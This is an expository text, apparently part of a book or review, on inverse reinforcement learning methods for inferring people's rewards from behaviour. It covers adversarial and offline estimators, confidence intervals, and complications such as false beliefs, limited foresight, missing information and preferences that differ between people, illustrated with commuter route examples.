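Both forms are easiest to use when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. With five features, the original method requires solving six systems of equations once, instead of solving the decision problem for every trial set of weights. But each system still has one equation per state, and the analyst needs transition probabilities. In a very large environment, most states appear in the records once or never, so their choice frequencies are of little use.

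### Neural rewards and sampled trajectories

In robotics, a state can include the angle and speed of every joint, so there are too many possible states to list. In 2016 Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel adapted maximum entropy IRL to such problems with a method called guided cost learning. It requires demonstrations and a robot or simulator that a program can control, and it represents the reward with a neural network instead of a weighted sum of features chosen in advance.

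Maximum entropy IRL compares what people did with what the model expects them to do. Guided cost learning estimates the expected behaviour from a sample of trajectories:

1. The program samples trajectories from its current policy.
2. It weights each one by $e^R$ divided by the probability that the policy would produce it, where $R$ is the trajectory's total reward under the current network.
3. It adjusts the network to raise the reward of the demonstrations relative to the weighted samples.
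4. It improves the policy with a few steps of reinforcement learning and starts again.

The weights correct for a policy that does not yet match the reward. Suppose the three commuter routes have equal rewards, but the current policy takes the highway half the time and each street route a quarter of the time. Each street trip counts twice as much as a highway trip, so every route has the same total weight. The correction becomes unreliable if the policy rarely takes a route that the model considers likely, because the estimate depends on a few trips with very large weights. Stopping the reinforcement learning after a few steps takes less computation than running it to completion, but the policy must still match the current reward closely enough for the samples to be useful.

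A neural network can represent rewards that depend on features no one thought to specify. It can also represent almost any shaped version of a reward, so a good fit is even weaker evidence that the analyst has found the right reward.

### Copying behaviour without a portable reward

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) in the same year. It takes demonstrations and a place to practise, and trains two networks against each other. One is a policy. The other, the discriminator, estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that a state and action came from a demonstration and not from the policy. As Rawat and Rust explain, the training of both networks depends on one quantity:

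$$J=\sum_{s,a}\Big[d_E(s,a)\,\log D(s,a)+d_\pi(s,a)\,\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

Here $d_E$ and $d_\pi$ measure how often the expert and the policy visit each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. Training adjusts the discriminator to maximize $J$ and the policy to minimize it, with a bonus for causal entropy. Reinforcement learning improves the policy by rewarding it for actions the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

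Suppose the commuter crosses the bridge on 30 per cent of mornings and the policy crosses it on 50 per cent. For the best discriminator, the probability that a trip came from the commuter is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375 for a bridge trip and 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5) = 0.583 for a highway trip. Using $\log D$ as the reward gives −0.98 for the bridge and −0.54 for the highway, so the policy shifts towards the highway. Once the policy also crosses the bridge on 30 per cent of mornings, both probabilities are 0.5 and both rewards are −0.69.

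Once the policy copies the commuter perfectly, the reward is therefore the same everywhere and contains no information about the commuter's preferences. Before that point, the reward depends on how often the commuter and the policy visit each place. Those visits depend on the road network as well as on what the commuter wants, so the reward could not be used to predict behaviour on a different network.

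Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Levine tried to obtain a portable reward in 2018 with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). They built the discriminator from the policy and a score with two parts:

$$D=\frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f=g(s,a)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

The network $g$ is meant to capture the reward and $h$ the shaping term, but writing the score $f$ in two parts does not by itself separate them correctly. When the policy matches the demonstrations, $D$ is one half, so $f$ equals the logarithm of the choice probability. This can happen when $g$ is the true reward and $h$ is the value function. It can also happen when $g$ is the logarithm of the policy and $h$ is zero, in which case $g$ only restates the choices.

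Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ recovers the reward up to a constant if each action leads to a known state, the true reward depends only on the current state, and the analyst restricts $g$ in the same way. The restriction helps because shaping adds an amount that depends on the next state, and therefore on the action. A function of the current state alone generally cannot represent that amount. Kuno Kim and colleagues showed in 2021 that recovering the reward also depends on how the possible moves connect the states.

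Fu and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated four-legged ant with two of its legs disabled. The ant trained with GAIL failed completely, while the reward from AIRL allowed a program to learn a new way of crawling. But the conditions of the proof are hard to meet when studying people. Replacing a bus engine costs money whatever the mileage, so a reward that depends only on mileage cannot include that cost. When outcomes are uncertain, the separation is only approximate.

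Rawat and Rust describe how Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) relaxed these conditions in a study of serial fiction by setting the reward for stopping to zero. A reader who stops gets no later rewards, so $h$ for a chapter must equal minus the logarithm of the probability of stopping there. Suppose that 20 per cent of readers stop after every chapter and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Then $h$ is 1.61, and the immediate reward for reading the next chapter is log 0.8 + 1.61 − 0.9 × 1.61 = −0.06. The next chapter alone is slightly less attractive than stopping, but readers usually continue because doing so lets them read later chapters. Lee and colleagues included the chapters' text in the state and estimated that charging for the most engaging chapters, while leaving weaker ones free, would increase revenue.

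### Learning from recorded transitions

Adversarial methods need an environment in which to run the policy, but social scientists usually have only a fixed set of records. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025), in *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, adapt the two-step method to avoid estimating transition probabilities. Their version uses records of a state, an action, and the next state and action. The reward must still be a weighted sum of known features, and the shocks must follow the Gumbel distribution.

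Their simpler version predicts the future total of each feature with a combination of chosen functions, such as powers of the state variables. Let $b(s,a)$ be the list of these functions and $c$ their coefficients. For one feature $\phi$, the computer finds the $c$ that satisfies

$$\sum_n b(s_n,a_n)\big[\phi_n+\gamma\,c\cdot b(s'_n,a'_n)-c\cdot b(s_n,a_n)\big]=0$$

The expression in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, which is the difference between the prediction at one step and the sum of the feature collected there and the discounted prediction at the next step. Averaging over many records replaces a calculation with transition probabilities. The system is quick to solve because it has one equation per function instead of one per state, but the analyst must choose functions that can describe the totals well.

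The second version uses a machine-learning method such as a random forest, which averages many decision trees. It predicts the totals in repeated rounds, each using the previous round's predictions for the next state. This can handle many more variables but takes longer. Adusumilli and Eckardt suggest 20 rounds by default. With a discount factor of 0.95, their error bound still allows up to 38 per cent of the initial error to remain after 20 rounds, so a good starting guess matters.

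Errors in the predicted totals also affect the reward weights. Adusumilli and Eckardt add a term that cancels the main effect of those errors, and they estimate the totals and the final weights from different halves of the data. They prove that the error in the weights then shrinks at the usual statistical rate, halving when the number of people quadruples.

They tested the methods on simulated firms deciding whether to operate in a market. The problem had seven unknown weights and five continuous variables, and each simulated dataset recorded 3,000 firms for two periods. Over 1,000 simulations, the average squared error was about a tenth that of two-step estimators that divide the variables into bins. The simpler version was also three times as fast as a method that works only for a narrower class of problems. *Reinforcement Learning Based Computationally Efficient Conditional Choice Simulation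 Estimation* (2026) combines temporal-difference learning with simulated future paths, so it again needs a model of the transitions.

### GLADIUS

In *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, Enoch Kang, Hema Yoganarasimhan and Lalit Jain estimate rewards without requiring them to be weighted sums of features. Their method, GLADIUS, takes recorded transitions, a discount factor and the known reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. One neural network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the value of each action. Its estimates must make the recorded choices probable and satisfy the soft Bellman equation for the anchor actions.

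The second requirement is difficult to check from single transitions. Suppose an action has a reward of zero and is equally likely to lead to a state with value −1 or one with value −3. Without discounting, the action's value is −2. The next state's value differs from this by 1 in every recorded transition, so the mean squared error is 1 even though the action's value is correct. A program that minimises this error can reduce it by moving its estimates for the two states closer together, which makes both estimates wrong.

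GLADIUS uses a second network, $\zeta(s,a)$, to predict the average value of the next state. In the example, this network's own mean squared error is also 1, and subtracting it leaves the correct error of zero. For each record, the quantity to minimise over $Q$ is

$$-\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)+\mathbf{1}[a=a_s]\Big\{\big(r+\gamma V_Q(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2-\gamma^2\big(V_Q(s')-\zeta(s,a)\big)^2\Big\}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a=a_s]$ is 1 for the anchor action $a_s$ and 0 otherwise, and $V_Q$ is the soft value of a state. The computer alternates between improving $\zeta$ and improving $Q$. The estimated reward of each action is then $Q(s,a)-\gamma\zeta(s,a)$.

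Kang and colleagues prove that this procedure approaches the true values if the first network can represent them and both networks satisfy a technical condition. Linear models and very wide networks can meet this condition. At the best rate they prove, quadrupling the data halves the statistical error, but halving the error from stopping the computation early takes 16 times as many steps.

The researchers tested GLADIUS on a simulated version of the bus problem with 20 levels of mileage. Keeping an engine cost 1 per mileage level each period, and replacing it cost 5. With 1,000 buses observed for 100 periods each, the estimated rewards differed from the true ones by an average of 0.52 per cent. Nested fixed point estimation had an error of 0.71 per cent, even though they gave it the exact transition probabilities and the correct reward formula. The reward implied by behaviour cloning, which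 only copies choices, was off by 72 per cent. Yet on three standard control tasks, behaviour cloning reproduced expert performance about as well as GLADIUS.

The average favours GLADIUS partly because most observations come from low mileages, as the estimated rewards for keeping an engine show.

| Mileage level | Observations | True reward | Nested fixed point | GLADIUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,994 | −1 | −1.01 | −1.00 |
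| 5 | 274 | −5 | −5.06 | −4.97 |
| 8 | 1 | −8 | −8.09 | −7.63 |
| 10 | 0 | −10 | −10.12 | −9.36 |

Nested fixed point estimation uses a reward formula to extrapolate from low mileages to high ones, while GLADIUS has to extrapolate without one. This matters for counterfactual predictions because, if engines became more expensive, the manager would keep them longer and more buses would reach the high mileages where GLADIUS is less accurate.

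Kang and colleagues then added irrelevant variables with about 20 possible values each, without specifying in the program that they were irrelevant. The average error rose to 1.24 per cent with two extra variables, 6.07 per cent with 20 and 11.35 per cent with 100, which produced about $10^{130}$ possible states. A huge number of states is therefore not an obstacle in itself if the reward is simple. But these extra variables were random numbers unrelated to the mileage or to one another. Real variables such as traffic, weather and time of day tend to change together, which makes it harder to tell which of them people respond to.

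### Confidence intervals for flexible rewards

Researchers can calculate the average error of a reward estimate only in a simulation, where they know the true reward. With real people, they need a confidence interval. Flexible methods make the interval difficult to construct because they smooth their estimates to avoid fitting noise, and this smoothing can shift the estimates by more than an ordinary interval allows for.

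Van der Laan and colleagues correct the estimate before computing the interval. They use machine learning to fit the choice probabilities, the transitions and the correction, then use separate data to measure how far the observed choices and transitions differ from the fitted ones.

Take a single choice between a highway and a bridge, where 70 per cent of drivers use the highway. A smoothed model puts this share at 60 per cent, so it gives the highway an advantage of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, when the true advantage is 0.85. In a separate sample of 1,000 drivers, 700 take the highway. The correction assigns 1/0.6 to each highway trip and −1/0.4 to each bridge trip, and its average is

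$$\frac{0.7}{0.6}-\frac{0.3}{0.4}=0.42$$

The corrected estimate is about 0.82, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.70 to 0.94 based on the variation between drivers. This interval contains the true value. An interval of the same width around the uncorrected estimate would run from 0.29 to 0.52 and exclude the true value. An analyst could count trips instead in this example, but not when every driver faces a different combination of traffic, weather and time.

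For choices made over time, a second term corrects for errors in the transitions. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the intervals become accurate as the number of independent trajectories grows, if the fitted quantities improve quickly enough and every action has some minimum probability in every state. A road that drivers almost never take would violate the last condition. An analyst can build an interval for the difference in total reward between two policies without knowing the average reward in each state, but needs that average to build an interval for the reward itself. If the analyst assumes the wrong average, more data will narrow the interval around the wrong value.

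### What model-free methods still assume

Researchers call methods such as GLADIUS model-free because they do not estimate transition probabilities. This helps with inferring a reward. Kang and colleagues explain that the analyst can then use the recorded transitions to predict how people would respond to a changed reward, such as a new toll. But if the transitions themselves change, as they would if roadworks sent bridge traffic to a different junction, the analyst needs a model of the new transitions.

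Rawat and Rust point out that these methods also assume rational expectations. Using recorded outcomes to value an action makes sense only if people expected those outcomes to be as common as they were. Suppose a traffic jam beyond the bridge adds ten minutes on one morning in ten, but a driver believes it happens on three mornings in ten. The driver acts as if the jam adds an average of three minutes per trip, while the recorded average is one. A model-free method will attribute the other two minutes to a dislike of the bridge.

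## People with false beliefs, limited foresight and missing information

A mistaken belief about traffic is one of several things an analyst can misread as a preference. People's actions depend on what they want, what they believe and how they plan, but records show only the combined result. An analyst who is wrong about one of these will usually be wrong about another too, because the estimates together have to fit the same behaviour.

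### Passing a faster road

A driver takes the highway to work every morning, a 20-minute trip. A new tunnel would get her there in 14 minutes, but she does not know it exists. An analyst who assumes she does know will conclude that she dislikes the tunnel enough to drive at least six extra minutes to avoid it. Under the softmax rule, the estimated dislike has no upper limit, because she never uses the tunnel and a stronger dislike always makes that behaviour more probable.

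Records from many drivers can hide the problem. Suppose that 40 of 100 drivers have not heard of the tunnel, and the other 60 have and care only about time. If a minute counts as −0.1 and $\sigma=1$, 65 per cent of the informed drivers use the tunnel, so 39 of the 100 drivers use it. An analyst who assumes that everyone is informed will infer that drivers dislike the tunnel as much as 10 extra minutes of driving. The analyst will also expect a road sign for the tunnel to have no effect, although it would raise the tunnel's share to 65 per cent.

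Limited foresight can produce a similar record, for example if the tunnel has a slow approach road and the driver compares only the first stretch of each route.

### Irrational planning or unusual goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never settle such questions. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is whatever turns rewards into behaviour, including every bias and mistake. A pair fits the person's policy $\pi$ if

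$$p(R)=\pi$$

For any reward function and any policy, some planner fits, because a planner can simply be a rule that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward. All of these accounts fit the driver on the highway:

- She likes the highway best and picks the road she likes best.
- She has no preferences and takes the highway out of a fixed rule.
- She likes the highway least and picks the road she likes least.

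Observing people in a second environment can remove the ambiguity caused by potential-based shaping, but only because the analyst assumes that they plan in the same known way in both. It does not help when the analyst doesn't know how they plan. However roadworks change the available roads, a driver who always picks her least favourite will still behave exactly like a driver with the opposite tastes who always picks her favourite. Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the analyst knows what the person would do in every situation.

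Anyone who acts on a person's behalf without knowing their reward function can do badly by that person. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that every policy has some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible mistake would. Suppose that two roads have unknown rewards between −1 and 1. A navigation program that always recommends the same road could lose 2 per trip compared with recommending the other road. Choosing by coin toss limits the average loss to 1, and no other rule can guarantee a smaller loss.

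When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Given the shortest program for any pair that fits, running its planner on its reward produces the policy. A few more lines turn that policy into a planner that ignores rewards, or into a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. These empty explanations are therefore almost as short as the shortest one. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds almost no length, since a program that looks for the lowest number doesn't need to be longer than one that looks for the highest.

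Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most people would consider reasonable is much longer, because it has to specify every bias. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include such details.

This part of the argument is less secure. A description of someone's goals and biases may be long, but so is a description of everything the person does, and the shortest way to generate the behaviour could be through the goals and biases that cause it. If the argument worked, a similar one would count against physics, where "laws" that just list every event also fit all the data. The sign reversal does not depend on this step, so we still cannot tell from simplicity alone whether the driver loves or hates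 the tunnel.

In everyday life nobody takes the reversed explanation seriously. People judge one another's motives all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which they did not learn from observing behaviour. Even the fairly weak assumption that people choose better options more often than worse ones rules out the driver who picks her least favourite road and the driver who ignores her own preferences. A reward that restates the driver's choices still fits, so the analyst also needs an anchor action or a short list of features.

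With such assumptions in place, more data can help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand, and Bob can beat her only if he holds two particular cards. Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want Bob to win because she is attracted to him, and infer from his confidence that he has the cards. These goals are exact opposites. A hand in which Alice can see Bob's cards would show which goal she has, as long as the observer assumes that she plays sensibly for whatever she wants.

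### How people infer one another's goals

In 2009 Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that observers work backwards from a person's actions to the goals that would make those actions sensible, which they called inverse planning. They showed people animations of a figure moving around obstacles, with three marked places as possible goals, and asked how likely each goal was. People's ratings were matched well by a model that assumed the figure usually moved efficiently, particularly when the model allowed the goal to change on the way.

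An observer can infer beliefs in the same way. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) sets out the calculation for an observer who is unsure of both the goal $g$ and the belief $b$. If the belief stays fixed, it simplifies to

$$P(g,b\mid a_{1:T})\ \propto\ P(g,b)\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(a_t\mid g,b)$$

The observer starts with a probability for each combination of goal and belief, then multiplies it by the probability of each observed action under that combination.

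Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the driver dislikes tunnels and, independently, a 30 per cent chance that she has not heard of this one. A driver who knew about the tunnel would take the highway on 90 per cent of mornings if she disliked tunnels and 35 per cent if she did not. After five highway mornings, the chance that she has not heard of the tunnel is 78 per cent and the chance that she dislikes tunnels is 37 per cent. Hundreds more highway mornings would make the observer nearly certain that she has not heard of it, and the chance that she dislikes tunnels would fall back to 20 per cent. But if a sign tells her about the tunnel after the first five mornings and she still takes the highway on the next five, the chance that she dislikes tunnels rises above 98 per cent.

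The animation study shows how observers reach their conclusions, but not whether those conclusions are right about real people. An analyst who reasons the same way will also adopt any mistaken assumptions the observers make.

### False beliefs and temptation

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built an inference program that allows for both mistaken beliefs and temptation. They model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value. With $k=1$ and steps of a day, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which counts as $55. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the $110. When the 30th day comes, the person takes the $100. An ordinary discount factor cannot produce this reversal, because it shrinks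 a reward by the same proportion for every extra day.

In one example, a person sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Suppose the shop is three steps from the start and the café four, and call their values $D$ and $V$. With a discount rate of $k=1$, the person heads for the café only if $V/5$ is more than $D/4$, and goes into the shop on reaching its door only if $D$ is more than $V/2$. An analyst who knows how strongly the person discounts can therefore infer from a single failed trip that the café is worth between 1.25 and 2 times as much as the doughnut. An analyst who assumes ordinary exponential discounting has to attribute the wasted steps to chance.

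Evans and colleagues call a person naive if their plan does not account for a temptation along the way, such as a shop. A sophisticated planner with the same tastes would take a longer route to avoid the shop. The researchers' program considers many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discount rates, noise levels and planning styles, and calculates how probable each one is given the observed path.

The researchers compared the program's conclusions with those of human judges. In one experiment, 120 people knew that the walker was well informed and had gone to the café before. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another, 71 people without that background wrote their own explanations. The program and these judges agreed on the three leading kinds of explanation, and both ranked false beliefs and a preference for one doughnut shop over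 another above temptation.

In a third experiment, 50 people saw the walker choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program estimated a 59 per cent chance that the walker preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the people thought the walker did. The reported margin of error was seven points, so they may have been evenly split. Even so, many of them did not assume, as a standard model would, that the more frequent choice was the preferred one.

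### Learning beliefs from tasks with a known goal

An analyst can sometimes measure beliefs instead of guessing them. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, do so by observing people in tasks where the goal is known. They assume that people choose by the softmax rule but calculate values with their own idea of what each action leads to. For task $i$, with known reward $R_i$, these values satisfy

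$$Q_i(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\hat T(s'\mid s,a)\big[R_i(s,a,s')+\gamma V_i(s')\big]$$

where $\hat T$ stands for the person's beliefs. The computer looks for the $\hat T$ that makes the observed actions most probable in all the tasks together. The analyst can then use it to infer rewards in new situations. If couriers aim only to arrive quickly, for example, their working trips could show what they believe about the tunnel, and this would help to interpret the trips they make in their free time.

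A single task is not enough to infer what a person believes their actions do, because a belief that every action leads straight to the goal would explain whatever the person did. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, and sometimes also assume that people's beliefs are close to the truth.

They first tested the method on a simulated person in a grid world whose beliefs about the controls were wrong. Maximum causal entropy IRL recovered the rewards accurately when it used the learned beliefs, but failed when it used the real effects of each action. Estimating rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, since the known rewards supply information that behaviour alone does not.

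Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The game is hard to control, and players often crashed. Their moves best matched a version of the game's physics that ran slower than the real one. Reddy and colleagues used this slower version to work out where each player was trying to go, and had the computer choose the thruster that would take the craft there. With this help, players crashed less and landed successfully more often. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

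The improvement is good evidence that the method can help people, but weaker evidence that the players believed the game was slow, because slow reactions could lead to similar moves. Reddy and colleagues also point out that people may know how something works but plan with a simpler model of it because the full calculation is too demanding.

Their method assumes that beliefs stay the same. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still learning to act well, such as a newcomer to a city who tries several roads before settling on one. They model one kind of learner whose average loss, compared with the best fixed strategy, shrinks towards zero, and another who gradually approaches softmax choice. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring these learners' preferences, and show that in other cases no guarantee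 is possible.

### Learned biases and limited attention

The methods of Evans and Reddy require the analyst to decide in advance what kind of mistake people make. In 2019 Rohin Shah, Noah Gundotra, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan tried to learn the planner from data instead. Armstrong and Mindermann called an early version of this work promising and described it as starting with a noisily rational planner and adapting it to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. Learning the planner could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias, but replacing an exact planner with a neural network reduced accuracy by more than learning the planner improved it.

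People may also attend only to information that seems worth the effort. William Hoiles, Vikram Krishnamurthy and Kunal Pattanayak tested this idea on YouTube comments in 2020. They used a test like Afriat's for purchases to check whether any utility function, combined with a penalty for the effort of attention, could account for how groups of users commented. They found such a combination for most groups, and the fitted model also predicted commenting accurately. As with Afriat's test, other goals may also fit the data.

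### Foresight that varies with the situation

Some route choice models limit how far ahead people look. Barnes and colleagues found that a fixed horizon of ten steps predicted Google Maps routes at least as well as an unlimited one. But a pedestrian may think further ahead on a quiet pavement than in front of an approaching car. In November 2026, Kim, Jeong and colleagues introduced a model in which foresight varies with the situation, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. It extends adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), in which a policy competes with a discriminator.

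The model contains several policies that share one reward function but differ in their planning depth $h$. During training, the policy with depth $h$ adds up the rewards over the next $h$ steps,

$$G^{(h)}_t=\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k\,r(s_{t+k},a_{t+k})$$

and relies on a learned estimate, called a critic, for everything later. A network called the router gives the probability $p(h\mid s)$ of each depth in each state. The predicted behaviour is the mixture

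$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_h p(h\mid s)\,\pi^h(a\mid s)$$

Suppose that when the pedestrian is near a car, the router assigns a probability of 0.7 to a short-sighted policy that waits 80 per cent of the time, and 0.3 to a far-sighted one that waits 40 per cent of the time. The model then predicts that they will wait with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68.

Estimation has two stages:

1. With every depth equally likely, the computer alternates between training the discriminator, which contains the reward function, and improving each policy by reinforcement learning.
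2. It then freezes the policies and adjusts the router to make people's recorded actions as probable as possible.

A policy can take into account rewards beyond its depth, because the critic also covers later rewards. If the critics were perfectly accurate, the expected training signal would be the same at every depth. The policies differ because the critics learn from a limited number of simulated episodes. Kim and colleagues therefore call the inferred depth a proxy for foresight.

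They tested the model on two simulated road tasks. In one, 52 people had 30 seconds to cross a road with traffic, and the model could choose depths of 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway, and the depths ranged from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. The researchers set aside 8 of the 40 crossing maps and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios for testing. The table shows how often each method's most probable action matched the person's actual action.

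| Method | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth chosen for each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth chosen for each state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behaviour cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |
| Time-to-collision rule | 48.5% | 79.4% |

The most informative comparison is between choosing the depth once per episode and choosing it at each state, because both versions use the same policies. Letting the depth change within an episode added 3.0 percentage points on the crossing task and 4.3 on the highway. On the crossing task, however, most of the improvement over standard AIRL came from using a single fixed depth.

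Behaviour cloning still predicted individual actions best, and on the highway, so did a simple rule based on the time left before a collision. The new model did slightly better than behaviour cloning when each controlled whole episodes. In the crossing task, its success rate differed from the participants' by an average of 17.8 points, compared with 19.0 for behaviour cloning and 28.0 for standard AIRL.

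It is less clear whether the model improves the inferred reward. Its rewards correlated with those from standard AIRL at about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 in the highway task, similar to the correlations between repeated runs of the same method. Nobody knows the participants' true rewards, so the researchers could not check which estimate was closer. The model also drops standard AIRL's shaping term, so if its policy matched people's choices perfectly, the reward would only restate those choices. In the fitted models the match was imperfect, and the reward and the policy sometimes favoured different actions.

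Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred depths with questionnaires. More anxious participants varied their depth less in the crossing task (a correlation of −0.30), but this was no longer statistically significant after controlling for task score. On the highway, the model gave more weight to deeper policies when a car was close ahead, and this shift was larger in more impulsive participants (a correlation of 0.42 after the same control). But the shift was not very reproducible when the researchers retrained the model. They suggest a more direct test, in which the same people are put under time pressure to see whether the inferred depth falls.

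### Information missing from the record

Sometimes people are well informed and plan well, but the analyst lacks information they had. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who prescribe treatment A to patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If a quarter of patients have low blood pressure but the dataset omits blood pressure, an analyst using standard IRL may conclude that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

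In May 2026 Benac and colleagues proposed a way to estimate how much information would have to be missing for the choices to look nearly optimal. For each episode $n$, such as one patient's stay in hospital, the method adds an adjustment to a shared reward function $\bar r$:

$$r_n(x,a)=\bar r(x,a)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\kappa(x,\mu_k)\,z_{n,k,a}$$

Here $x$ is the recorded information. The function $\kappa$ is close to 1 when $x$ is near a reference point $\mu_k$ and close to 0 elsewhere, so each coefficient $z_{n,k,a}$ makes action $a$ more or less attractive in one kind of situation. The computer first fits the shared reward without adjustments, then keeps that reward fixed and looks for small adjustments that explain the remaining choices. The average total size of the coefficients measures how much could be missing.

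For the commuter who takes the highway on seven mornings and the bridge on three, the highway's reward is higher by 0.85 on average. To make the bridge the better choice on those three mornings, an analyst would have to raise its reward by at least 0.85 on each, an average of about 0.25 per morning over all ten.

The method gave sensible results in simulations where Benac and colleagues knew what was missing. In a navigation task, the size of the adjustment was 1.2 when one hidden fact determined which way to turn once, 1.1 when one hidden fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when two separate hidden facts determined two turns. In a simulation of cancer treatment, the adjustment rose from 0.54 to 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's condition.

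They then applied it to real intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. Each hour, clinicians could give intravenous fluid, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither. The full record contained 14 clinical measurements and the time.

| Recorded information used | Actions matched by standard IRL | Actions matched after adjustment | Size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |
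| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.6 |
| Time and all 14 measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |

Adding measurements that gave little information about treatment hardly changed the result, while adding all the measurements cut the adjustment by more than half. The remaining 5.6 may reflect bedside observations that were missing from the dataset. It could equally reflect differences between clinicians, or mistakes, because the method assumes that the clinicians acted almost optimally.

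The rise to about 90 per cent is unsurprising, because the computer fits up to 120 coefficients to each stay using the actions from that same stay. It does not show how closely the method would match decisions for new patients. The size also has no clinical unit and depends on how much randomness the analyst allows in the choices. The method leaves the shared reward as standard IRL estimated it, so it is more useful for comparing sets of recorded variables, or for finding situations where something seems to be missing, than for correcting that reward.

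### How much a wrong choice model matters

No model of choice will be exactly right, so it matters which errors seriously distort the results. In a 2023 mathematical analysis, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate treat an error as harmless if the inferred reward function has the same best policies as the true one in the same environment.

By this standard, Bayesian IRL, which applies the softmax rule to ordinary Bellman values, works even when people's errors do not follow that rule, as long as they take every action sometimes and the best action most often. The inferred strength of their preferences may still be wrong, which would affect a forecast of how drivers respond to a toll. The driver who has never heard of the tunnel does not meet the condition, because the road she takes most often is not the best one for her.

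Other models are less robust. Maximum causal entropy IRL tolerates a wrong noise scale but little else, and a model of perfect optimality tolerates no departure from its assumptions. Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the three is robust to even a small error in the discount factor or transition probabilities. These are worst-case results, so the analyst will reach wrong conclusions for some reward functions but not necessarily for all.

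A small error in the assumed discount factor distorts predictions most when large costs and benefits almost cancel out. Suppose a yearly travel pass costs a commuter 50 units of reward now and brings 50 next year. If next year's rewards count for 0.99 of their value, the pass is worth −0.5 overall, and 38 per cent of commuters buy it. An analyst who knows the cost but assumes a factor of 0.97 will infer from this share that the benefit is about 51. If the benefit came immediately, half of commuters would buy the pass, but the analyst would predict nearly three quarters.

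## Preferences that differ between people or change over time

Basic IRL methods fit one reward function to a whole set of trajectories. This is reasonable if one person with stable preferences produced them all. But mobility records usually come from thousands of people, and a person's priorities can change from year to year or even during a trip.

### One reward for two groups

Suppose 100 drivers choose between a highway and a bridge that take equally long. Half of them enjoy the view, so crossing the bridge is worth +2 to them. The other half are afraid of heights, so crossing is worth −2 to them. Under the softmax rule with $\sigma=1$, 88 per cent of the drivers who enjoy the view take the bridge, compared with 12 per cent of those who are afraid of heights. Half of all trips therefore use the bridge, and an analyst who fits one reward to all the drivers gets a weight of zero for the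 bridge. The analyst would wrongly conclude that drivers don't care about the bridge, when every one of them does.

The single reward also gives wrong forecasts. If roadworks add 10 minutes to the bridge and each extra minute lowers the reward by 0.1, it predicts that 27 per cent of trips will still use the bridge. The actual share would be 39 per cent, because most people who enjoy the view would put up with the delay. If the bridge closed, the analyst would estimate a loss of 7 minutes per trip for everyone. The actual loss would be about 21 minutes for those who enjoy the view and 1 minute for the nervous drivers.

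If each driver makes only one trip, all under the same conditions, the analyst can't detect the problem, because 100 indifferent drivers would also split evenly. A second trip per driver helps, because about 79 per cent of the drivers in the example would choose the same road twice, compared with 50 per cent of indifferent drivers. One trip each can also be enough if delays or tolls vary between trips, because a mixed population responds to those changes differently from a uniform one.

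### Estimating differences between people

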